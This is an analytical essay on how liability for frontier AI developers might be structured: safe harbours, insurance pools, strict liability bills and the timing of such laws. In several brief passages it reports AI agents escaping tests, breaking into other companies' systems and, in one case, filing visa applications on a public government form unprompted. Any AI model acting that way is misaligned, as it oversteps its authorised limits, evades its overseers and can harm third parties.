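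Before deployment, the developer must publish a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results and limitations, and a model specification, which describes how the developer wants it to behave. It must also tell professionals about known failures and suitable uses. It can redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. A developer loses the protection if it commits reckless or wilful misconduct.

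Suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool to read scans, and on March 1 the developer discovers that the tool misses a certain kind of tumour. The developer has 30 days to update its documents. If the tool misses a patient's tumour on March 20, the developer is still protected unless it was reckless. If the developer has not updated the documents by April 10, and the flaw harms another patient because the radiologist didn't know about it, that patient can sue but must still prove negligence or a defect.

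Under this bill, a developer could sell a carelessly designed tool, describe it honestly, rely on professionals not to buy it, and still be shielded. This is more reasonable for doctors than for the public, since a doctor can judge the tool and usually carries malpractice insurance. A patient also knows who the radiologist is, whereas Kenneth Zeran could not identify the person who had wronged him. But if the radiologist used the tool sensibly, the patient may have no claim against anyone, even if the developer was careless.

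The RISE Act would pre-empt state claims that fall within the safe harbour, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation. It has no sunset clause. The bill was meant to take effect on December 1, 2025, but Congress has not enacted it, and it will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

### Protection in exchange for private inspection

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers submit to inspection by a private body that the government authorises and oversees. If the body found that a developer met a heightened standard of care, people harmed by users' misuse of its models could not sue the developer in tort. The body might check how the developer protects its training data, resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and watches for illicit requests.

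The shield would not cover civil rights or consumer protection law, and the scheme would not apply to physical products such as robots and self-driving cars. Ball also regards the scheme as suited to a transition period. Once advanced AI is established, a stricter or lighter system may be better.

Suppose a fraudster uses a certified model to imitate a company's finance director and steals $2 million. The company can sue the fraudster, who may be impossible to find or have no money left, but it can't sue the developer. If the inspectors did their job, the company loses little, because a developer that really met a heightened standard would probably have won a negligence case anyway. The developer mainly avoids legal fees and the risk of a mistaken verdict. If the inspectors were lax, the company loses a claim it should have won.

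The scheme depends on the quality of the inspectors, and Ball would let several of them compete on cost and method. Competition could reward good inspectors, but it could also reward lenient ones, and Ball acknowledges this danger and proposes safeguards. The scheme also works only if developers want the protection. When the European Commission rejected a similar condition for platforms, it predicted that companies facing few realistic claims would ignore the new duties.

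The White House may create a system partly like this one. It has an accord on AI with six frontier developers, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, may allow industry leaders to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. But an organisation run by the developers would be less independent than the competing inspectors in Ball's plan.

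### Relief for companies that report attacks

The same White House task force discussed a narrower protection on November 12, 2026. *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, says members considered how to encourage banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. This would mainly help companies hit by AI-driven attacks, not the developers of the AI.

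One precedent is a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats. It protects companies that monitor their systems in ways that wiretapping rules might otherwise forbid, and it is due to expire in December 2026. The privacy group EPIC opposes a broader Senate proposal to limit major technology firms' liability and the states' power to enforce the law against them. EPIC's *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement* argues that the threats AI poses to data make this a bad time for the proposal.

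Reporting relief could also be useful for AI developers, since several took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had escaped. A cautious version would encourage disclosure by reducing regulatory penalties for prompt reports, while still letting victims sue as before.

### A closer copy of the nuclear law

Cristian Trout, a researcher at an AI insurance company, has proposed that frontier developers bear limited, strict and exclusive liability for catastrophic events. Developers would have to insure against that liability. The rule would also apply to events that could easily have become catastrophic.

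Suppose an AI agent cuts off a city's electricity and people die. Under exclusive liability, the victims would claim from the developer, up to the cap, without having to prove carelessness or work out whether the developer, the cloud provider or the power company was at fault. This rule goes further than Price-Anderson, under which a supplier can still be legally liable even though the operator's cover pays. It could also make deployers less careful, because a power company that gave the agent foolish instructions would escape liability.

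A legislature would have to choose the cap, decide whether the law should expire, and define a catastrophe in advance. The nuclear industry's experience with such a definition is discouraging, because regulators decided that even Three Mile Island was not an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence".

### When does insurance make an industry safer?

Compulsory insurance ensures that victims receive some money, but it is less certain to make developers more careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) compares two effects. Insurance weakens a company's reason to avoid accidents, because the insurer pays for them. But insurers can also inspect a company, charge it more for taking risks or refuse to cover it, and they sometimes fund safety research and lobby for stricter regulation. Insurance makes an industry safer only if these efforts outweigh the company's weaker incentive to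 avoid accidents.

An example shows why the amount of cover matters. A developer has $5 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of harm. A safeguard costing $60 million a year would halve that chance and so prevent $100 million of expected annual harm, which makes it worth buying. The table assumes that premiums equal expected claims.

| Compulsory insurance | Can the insurer verify the safeguard? | What the safeguard saves the developer each year | Does the developer buy it? |
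|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | $25 million | No |
| $500 million | Yes | $27.5 million | No |
| $20 billion | Yes | $100 million | Yes |
| $20 billion | No | Nothing | No |

Insurance of $500 million, the amount a large nuclear site carries, barely changes the developer's decision about the safeguard. Full cover gives the developer a strong reason to be careful if the insurer can check the safeguard. If the insurer can't, the developer has less reason to be careful than it would without insurance.

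Trout first asks whether an industry has problems that insurance could correct, and finds several in frontier AI. A catastrophe could cost more than a developer owns. Developers are racing for market share, and each pays the full cost of safety research that also helps its rivals. Founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. Insurance also has more to add when the victims aren't customers, because they can't punish a dangerous product by taking their business elsewhere.

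It is also unclear whether insurers would push AI developers to be safer. Some insurers have inspected their customers and spread good practice, but others have charged too little to win business, or have encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. AI risks are hard to price because the technology is new and changes quickly. If experts' estimates of the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the fair annual premium would range from $1 million to $100 million. In a competitive market, the insurer with the most optimistic estimate would win the business and have the least reason to demand safeguards.

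Trout therefore prefers a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. It would cover only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies tend to exclude. A mutual can correct a bad guess more easily, because its owners can keep or refund any surplus. It would also benefit from safety research that makes all its members safer. Trout doesn't expect such an insurer to emerge on its own, so governments would have to require the cover. They should also stop a developer from using an insurer that it alone owns, since the developer would still bear the risk.

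The nuclear industry's mutual for on-site damage shows that such an insurer is possible. There is much less evidence that liability insurers made reactors safer, since they varied premiums only modestly and relied on government safety rules. Trout makes a good case that insurance could improve AI safety, but it is much less clear that insurers could judge a frontier model well enough to do so.

Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Politico that compulsory insurance would be a "decent step" because it would push insurers to find out what the risks are.

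### Do the precedents fit?

| | Online services, 1996–2000 | Nuclear power | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who causes the harm | Mostly users | Mostly operators and suppliers | Users, deployers or the system itself |
| Members of a shared pool | No pool | 95 reactors | Perhaps six developers |
| Can insurers price the losses? | No catastrophic losses to price | Small accidents, but not the worst ones | Perhaps small incidents, but not catastrophes |
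| Safety regulator | None | A federal agency licenses each plant | No American agency licenses models |
| Structure of the industry | Many young firms | A few large suppliers and many utilities | A few very large developers |

The internet shields protect companies from liability for harmful material that somebody else wrote. Ball's plan resembles the DMCA because it protects a company from liability for what its users do if the company meets certain conditions. The comparison is reasonable for fraud, but it doesn't work for agents that act on their own. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public State Department form (Aydogan 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). No customer had misused the model, so a shield for user misuse would not have applied.

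The nuclear precedent also counts against a broad shield for misuse. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that a nuclear operator remains liable for harm by outsiders if its security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems. The comparison fits the theft of a model better than misuse by a paying customer, since a power plant does not let the public operate its reactor.

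SB 3444 would have protected a developer equally whether a terrorist used its model to make a weapon or the model itself went out of control. Like Price-Anderson, it dealt with disasters, but it lacked that act's fund for victims. The RISE Act has no close match among the four older shields. Its document requirements resemble the DMCA's conditions for protection, but it covers errors made by the developer's own product, and a doctor or lawyer decides whether to rely on that product.

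#### The missing regulator

The nuclear liability cap came with a licensing system for plants, but a cap for AI developers would not. Law professor Gabriel Weil told Politico that government coverage of the largest AI risks, without nuclear-style regulation, would be like "giving up on policy for mitigating those risks". He added that scientists know fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters but have no similar agreement about AI.

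Even basic information is hard to obtain. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation, which could provide the information an insurer would want when setting a premium.

Kierans and colleagues suggest that a liability cap could persuade developers to adopt better safety standards, with a federal body certifying that they had done so. They cite Price-Anderson as a model for voluntary adoption. But nuclear safety standards were never voluntary, because an operator needed a licence whether or not it wanted the cap. The Act therefore offers little evidence about whether a cap can replace compulsory rules, though the idea might still work for AI.

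#### Six developers on nuclear terms

Suppose the six developers in the White House accord formed a pool on the terms that now apply to large reactors. After an accident, the responsible developer's insurance would pay the first $500 million. Each of the six would then owe up to $158 million.

| | Reactors today | Six developers, same terms | Six developers, same total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance of the responsible firm or site | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
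| Members of the pool | 95 | 6 | 6 |
| Most that each member owes | $158 million | $158 million | $2.5 billion |
| Total available | $15.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $15.5 billion |
| Each member's share of the pooled payment | About 1% | About 17% | About 17% |

The $1.4 billion in the second column is only slightly more than the damage at which SB 3444 would have begun to protect developers. To match the nuclear total, each developer would have to promise $2.5 billion. An electricity company with 20 reactors would already owe more than that, almost $3.2 billion, after the worst kind of nuclear accident. A very large technology company could probably pay $2.5 billion, but a developer with $5 billion in assets would lose half of them because of a competitor's mistake.

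A small pool is also fragile. If one developer went bankrupt, the pool would lose $2.5 billion, a sixth of the shared money, whereas closing one reactor takes only about 1% out of the nuclear pool. Several developers might have accidents in the same year, because they build similar systems in similar ways.

Until there were 80 large reactors, the government covered the nuclear liability that the industry could not. Frontier AI may never have 80 developers, so if the government agreed to cover what six AI companies could not, it might have no natural way to withdraw. To end its coverage, it would have to raise each developer's contribution, which the companies would have good reason to resist.

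One advantage of a small pool is that a developer that must pay a sixth of the bill for a rival's accident has a strong reason to want that rival inspected. But rivals are unlikely to show each other their unreleased models, and Ball notes that sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law, so an insurer or another outside body would have to do the inspections.

#### An industry that is already concentrated

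Section 230 and the DMCA protected large companies such as AOL and thousands of small ones that could not have afforded many lawsuits. That reason for a shield is much weaker for frontier AI. SB 3444 would have covered only models that needed enormous amounts of computing. According to PPC Land, Wired reported that it would probably apply to OpenAI, Google, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. A company that can spend $100 million on computing for one model can also pay for lawyers and at least some insurance.

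Start-ups that build products on other companies' models have a better case for help, but none of these proposals is mainly for them. The RISE Act might protect some of them, if they count as developers. SB 3444 would have shielded the developer of the underlying model and left the start-ups liable, which would have given an injured person more reason to sue them.

Frontier AI is already concentrated, and a shield granted now could help keep it that way. A flat charge of $2.5 billion after an accident would shut out almost any new developer. Congress could instead set the charge at, say, 5% of annual revenue, so that a developer with revenue of $50 billion would owe $2.5 billion and one with revenue of $1 billion would owe $50 million. But the pool would depend even more on its largest members, and a small developer with a dangerous model would contribute far less than the harm it could do.

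## Should AI developer liability be settled now or later?

Lawmakers could make frontier developers strictly liable now, shield them from liability now, leave the question to the courts, or pass a rule that expires unless they renew it. Each choice involves a guess about harms that have mostly not happened yet.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, governments can easily change its course, but they know little about the harm it will do. By the time they know, companies and customers have come to depend on it, and change has become expensive. When Congress passed Section 230 in 1996, it could have written almost any rule for online services, but it could not foresee social media. It now knows the law's effects but can't agree on how to change it.

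Frontier AI is somewhere between these two stages. Its worst harms remain uncertain, although agents have already escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. But a few very large companies dominate the industry, so it may already be hard to change.

If lawmakers wait, courts and companies decide who is liable in the meantime. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Maybe Section 230 doesn’t shield AI companies from liability, after all*, describes a German ruling that makes Google responsible for its chatbot's errors. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, says in a summary of model legislation, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), that developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can do little to test or fix a model.

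For instance, a start-up that builds a hospital tool on a frontier model might agree to cover any damages the developer owes. If the model injures patients and a court orders the developer to pay $20 million, the developer can demand that money from the start-up. If the start-up has only $2 million, the contract would bankrupt it, and the developer would bear the other $18 million. The contract can't take away the claims of patients who never signed it.

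### Strict liability now

Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Strict liability already applies to those two activities because they are uncommon and remain dangerous even when done carefully. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two gaps in current American law: victims must prove negligence, and courts can rarely award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's own loss.

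Punitive damages matter here because some disasters would cost more than any company or insurer could pay. Weil would have courts charge developers for that risk when they cause a smaller accident of the same kind. Suppose a way of testing agents has a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from the catastrophe is $100 million, but the developer would go bankrupt before paying for it. If courts added $10 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happened, the developer would also expect to pay $100 million (1% of $10 billion) for the risk of catastrophe.

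State courts could make this change without legislation, according to an article from the Institute for Law & AI. But a court would have to estimate the probability of something that has never happened, and billions of dollars would depend on its estimate. Because the developer must also be able to pay, Weil's framework, as outlined in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), requires insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities.

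The best argument for acting early is that lawmakers can impose strict liability without knowing much. Another article from the Institute for Law & AI argues that liability can work even when people disagree widely about the risks. A developer that estimates a 1-in-100,000 yearly chance of a $10 billion accident expects to pay $100,000 a year and will carry on much as before. One that estimates a 1-in-100 chance expects to pay $100 million a year and will spend heavily on safety. If the optimists are right, the rule costs them almost nothing. But an overconfident developer will still take too little care.

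The Future of Life Institute published two model bills for state legislatures in July 2026. One, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, would make a developer strictly liable if its frontier model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, by contrast, used similar figures to protect developers from liability for harm that large. The ARCH Act would also void contracts that make customers cover a developer's liability. Deployers would owe nothing under the Act but would remain liable under other law.

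The thresholds apply to total harm over any twelve months as well as to harm from a single event. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could therefore reach the threshold without any one disaster, if courts found that it had caused 100 separate deaths within a year.

The companion bill, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, covers smaller harms. It would classify frontier models as products and require developers to keep safety records for six years. If a developer could not produce these records, a court could assume they would have hurt the developer's case.

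The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when the evidence is inside a few laboratories. But the rule on records would already help them prove it, so the case for strict liability must rest mainly on the claim that reasonable care can't eliminate the danger. That claim is plausible today but may not be true in ten years, and the ARCH Act has no expiry date or review. The Act also doesn't require insurance, so a developer with $5 billion in assets could still pay no more than that in damages.

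An early strict liability rule could also cause structural lock-in. The ARCH Act would hold a developer that releases a model's weights, the files needed to run it, liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those involving versions that other people modified. Because the developer can't recall the weights once they are released, it might decide not to release them, which would help companies that keep their models closed.

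### Protection now

Supporters of early protection worry that the risk of liability will keep companies from releasing useful products. People harmed by an AI product can complain to a newspaper or a senator, but a patient whom an unreleased product would have cured doesn't know what they missed. Investors are also deciding now which companies to fund, and a shield that arrives in five years won't bring back any small developers that have closed or sold themselves to larger ones by then.

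Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued that generative AI needs protection like Section 230 because lawsuits would otherwise severely damage innovation. Matt Perault has predicted that companies facing long, costly litigation over a model's answers would "narrow the scope and scale of deployment dramatically". The American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* agrees that a broad shield would encourage development, but warns that harmful content could spread. It prefers narrow laws on particular harms, such as deepfakes, while courts resolve the remaining questions.

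Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, thinks it is too early to judge developers by existing tort law because nobody has settled what careful AI development looks like. He also doubts that state judges have the expertise to apply that law consistently. The Institute for Law & AI disputes his argument. Thierer and Frazier both testified at the September 2025 hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025).

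*Sorry Sydney*, an essay from the digital rights group Public Knowledge, answers Perault with an analogy. It argues that a national restaurant chain can better afford a food poisoning suit than a small café can, but that this is no reason to hold small cafés to a weaker food safety standard. The essay proposes starting with ordinary liability and reconsidering if lawsuits turn out to hold back real benefits.

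Early protection has also lost support in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned a House committee in September about AI leaders asking for any kind of liability exemption, according to *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026).

### What lawsuits did to medical implants

The best evidence that uncertain liability can hold back innovation comes from medical implants. *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) studies what happened after Vitek, whose jaw implants had been breaking up inside patients, went bankrupt in June 1990. With Vitek gone, 1,605 patients and spouses sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of polymer for each implant and earned a few thousand dollars in all. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40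 million.

DuPont stopped selling material for permanent implants of any kind, and other large suppliers also left the market. In one survey, about 60% of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly because they feared lawsuits.

Galasso and Luo use a simple model to explain why a supplier might leave instead of raising its price. Suppose the most that each implant maker would pay for a unit of material is spread evenly between nothing and $1, and the material costs nothing to produce. Without liability, the supplier earns the most by charging 50¢ and selling to half of them. If each sale brings 50¢ of expected legal costs, the best price is 75¢ and only a quarter buy. At $1 of expected costs, no price that implant makers would pay leaves a profit, so the supplier does better to serve only its other customers.

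To measure the effect, they compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995, excluding jaw and breast implants, whose makers were themselves being sued. After 1990, implant patents fell 36% relative to the other devices. American companies' implant patents also fell relative to those of foreign companies, which could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Both groups faced American product liability when they sold in the United States, so the loss of suppliers probably caused much of the decline. Patents for the polymers did not fall, because implants were a trivial part of that market.

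By a rough estimate, the missing devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year in lost benefits. That figure does not fully subtract the harm some of those devices might have done.

Congress passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act in 1998, after filibusters blocked earlier bills in 1992 and 1994 and President Clinton vetoed another in 1996. The Act protects a supplier if its material was not defective and it took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant. Implant patents recovered four or five years after the Act passed. The Act may not be the only cause, since implant makers had also found other suppliers and offered them better insurance. Relative to patents for other devices, implant patents did not rise above their old level, which suggests that the missing inventions were lost and not just delayed.

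Galasso and Luo suggest that AI could have a similar problem. A frontier developer sells one model to many small companies in many fields. If a medical start-up harms patients and goes bankrupt, the patients will seek compensation from the developer. A developer that earned $10,000 from the start-up might then refuse all medical customers.

But DuPont knew little about implants, while a frontier developer trains and tests its own model and can often monitor how customers use it. The 1998 Act is therefore a good precedent for protecting a developer when a start-up modifies its model badly, but not when the developer's own agents escape. The ARCH Act would do the reverse of the 1998 Act by making the supplier liable and sparing the companies that build on its model. Although it covers only catastrophes, developers might respond by turning away customers in the riskiest fields, such as power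 grids.

Lawsuits against the company that made the product seem to do less damage. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) examined 37 large groups of cases involving leading makers of medical devices. During the litigation, which typically lasted seven years, the companies introduced about 40% fewer new products in the category at issue. The rate of new products recovered soon after the litigation ended, and patenting never fell. Devices introduced afterward also had fewer and less severe safety problems. For AI, this suggests that fear of liability would do the most damage to a company facing suits over someone else's product in a market where it earns little.

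### Leave it to the courts

Courts can learn as they go, because a judge rules on harm that has already happened, with evidence from both sides, and a mistaken ruling in Ohio doesn't bind courts in Texas. A legislature writing a statute in 2026 has to guess what AI agents will be doing in 2036.

The lawyer Ryan Clarkson, who has brought several suits against AI companies, thinks existing consumer-protection and product liability law can largely hold them accountable. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) quotes Clarkson as saying that law firms can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is gridlocked. But the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law. Supporters of strict liability therefore have a reason to seek legislation.

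Even Paul Ohm, who praised the common law's flexibility to the Senate, doesn't want to rely on it alone. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Ohm expects "a lot of confusing case law" and would prefer a statute. Ohm urged strict liability when agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure. Mackenzie Arnold had earlier proposed much the same for infrastructure attacks and weapons of mass destruction, citing Congress's strict liability for releases of hazardous chemicals.

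The implant cases show the risk of relying on courts to settle liability. Established rules already protected suppliers like DuPont, and courts applied them correctly. Suppliers still left the market because they did not want to spend ten years proving they were not liable.

Some people who want courts to handle AI liability also use liability as an argument against safety rules. Stanciuc reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, joined Bessent in arguing that existing liability law works better than new regulation. Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, replies that supporting liability gives no reason to oppose regulation. Marcus seems right, because a damages award can't undo a catastrophe, and the company responsible may lack the assets to pay it.

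### Section 230 as a lesson

At a Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Dick Durbin told OpenAI's Sam Altman that Section 230 had absolved the industry from liability "for a period of time as it came into being", and asked what Congress should learn from that. Altman said he did not yet know the right answer, but that a very new technology needed a new framework and that both companies and users bear responsibility. Marcus, who testified alongside Altman, calls OpenAI's later support for the Illinois shield "pretty much the opposite" of what Altman said there. That is a little unfair, since Altman had promised only to work on the question, but OpenAI did go from having no answer to supporting protection against its largest potential losses in less than three years.

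Durbin's history is wrong in a way that matters for timing, because Section 230 has no expiry date.

In *Learning From Section 230*, his March 2026 testimony to the Senate, former congressman Brad Carson called the statute a "meta-law", meaning one that decides who will govern an industry rather than how it will be governed. He argued that the first such law is often the last major one, because it gives some people the power to resist corrections. In *A New Section 230* (2025), he had already called federal pre-emption of state AI laws "version 2.0" of the statute.

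Carson is right that Section 230's immunity gave courts little chance to develop their own rules, and this is the most useful lesson for AI. But calling federal pre-emption a repeat of Section 230 goes too far. Carson agrees that the statute's text does not cover what a model writes, and a federal law could replace state testing rules while still allowing negligence suits.

Carson's phrase "nearly uncorrectable" is also too strong, since both Congress and the courts have narrowed the immunity. Carson describes a few websites that came to control almost all public communication, but the evidence that Section 230 gave them that control is weak. Politicians who cite Section 230 as the lesson of early shields tend to omit the airlines' liability cap, which governments ended, and the 1998 implant law, which seems to have helped.

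### How likely is repeal?

Whether an early shield is a reasonable gamble depends on how likely lawmakers are to withdraw it in time. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI's harms prove mild, in which case the shield is worth +10 because it brings useful products sooner. There is a 30% chance that they prove severe, in which case the shield is worth −40. Having no shield is worth zero. If *r* is the chance that lawmakers repeal the shield in the severe case before the loss occurs, then:

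- Permanent shield: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5
- Shield that lawmakers may repeal: 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 × (1 − *r*) = −5 + 12*r*

The shield breaks even when *r* is 5/12, or about 42%. Since these inputs are invented, it helps to see how the break-even value changes with them.

| Chance of severe harm | Loss if severe | Value of a permanent shield | *r* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | +5 | None |
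| 20% | 40 | 0 | None |
| 30% | 40 | −5 | 42% |
| 40% | 40 | −10 | 63% |
| 30% | 100 | −23 | 77% |

Someone who puts the chance of severe harm from AI at 10% can support a permanent liability shield even if it would never be repealed. Much of the disagreement over when to settle liability is therefore about how dangerous AI is.

Treating waiting as worth zero also favours the early shield, because Congress can still grant one later, as it did for implant suppliers. Suppose that if the harms prove mild, there is a 50% chance that Congress grants a late shield, and that this shield is worth 6 instead of 10. Waiting is then worth 2.1 (0.7 × 0.5 × 6), and an early shield needs an *r* of about 59% to match it.

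The historical record suggests a much lower figure. Congress has directly narrowed Section 230 once in 30 years. If that means a 1-in-30 chance each year, the chance of a cut is about 16% within five years and about 29% within ten. Even these estimates are high, because the 2018 law covered only one subject and followed the harm it addressed, and *r* excludes repeals that come after the loss. Congress likewise removed the liability cap for some small passenger vessels only after the *Conception* fire, and it raised the nuclear premiums after Three Mile Island. Marcus notes that the legislation tracker GovTrack gives the Senate's bill to end Section 230 a 1% chance of becoming law, though few bills pass.

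The record could also understate *r*. Most legislators never concluded that Section 230 or the nuclear cap was causing severe harm, so their inaction doesn't show what they would do if they did. After the United States gave notice that it would leave the Warsaw Convention, airlines accepted a much higher liability cap within six months. For an ordinary permanent shield, an *r* of 10 to 30% still seems a better guess than 42%.

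### A rule that expires

A provisional law could raise *r*, because if a shield ends after three years unless Congress renews it, opponents don't need a majority to repeal it. Lawmakers can also help small companies now without predicting what AI will be like in 2040.

The time-limited AI proposals in Congress have so far mostly been bars on state laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws by 99 votes to 1, according to StateScoop, a news site on state technology policy. The June 2026 House draft would last three years. Neither is quite a provisional shield in this sense, because that would also require a serious review of what happened under it.

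An expiry date helps only if a warning comes before the loss. If there is a 60% chance of a warning and a 70% chance that Congress then lets the shield end in time, the chance of both, *r*, is 42%. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told senators in September 2026 that the recent incidents with agents were "our warning shots". But Senator Andy Kim said at the same hearing that many incidents may never become public. A provisional shield should therefore require developers to report incidents, because otherwise its reviewers will know little more than the legislators who passed it.

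The older shields also suggest how to write the deadline, since past deadlines led to better terms more often than they ended protection. If AI models released before the deadline kept their protection, as existing reactors did, developers would have a reason to release models early. Congress could instead limit protection to claims for harm that occurs before the deadline, regardless of when the company released the model.

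A three-year limit would make the shield less attractive to investors. A start-up that needs six years to bring a medical product to market gains nothing from three years of protection. A longer shield would help it more, but would also allow more time for the loss to occur before Congress had to vote.

A strict liability law could also be written to expire, which would answer the worry that the ARCH Act treats today's dangers as permanent. If it expired, injured people could still sue for negligence under rules that courts had continued to develop. After an immunity expires, courts have to start developing those rules for an industry that has already grown without them.
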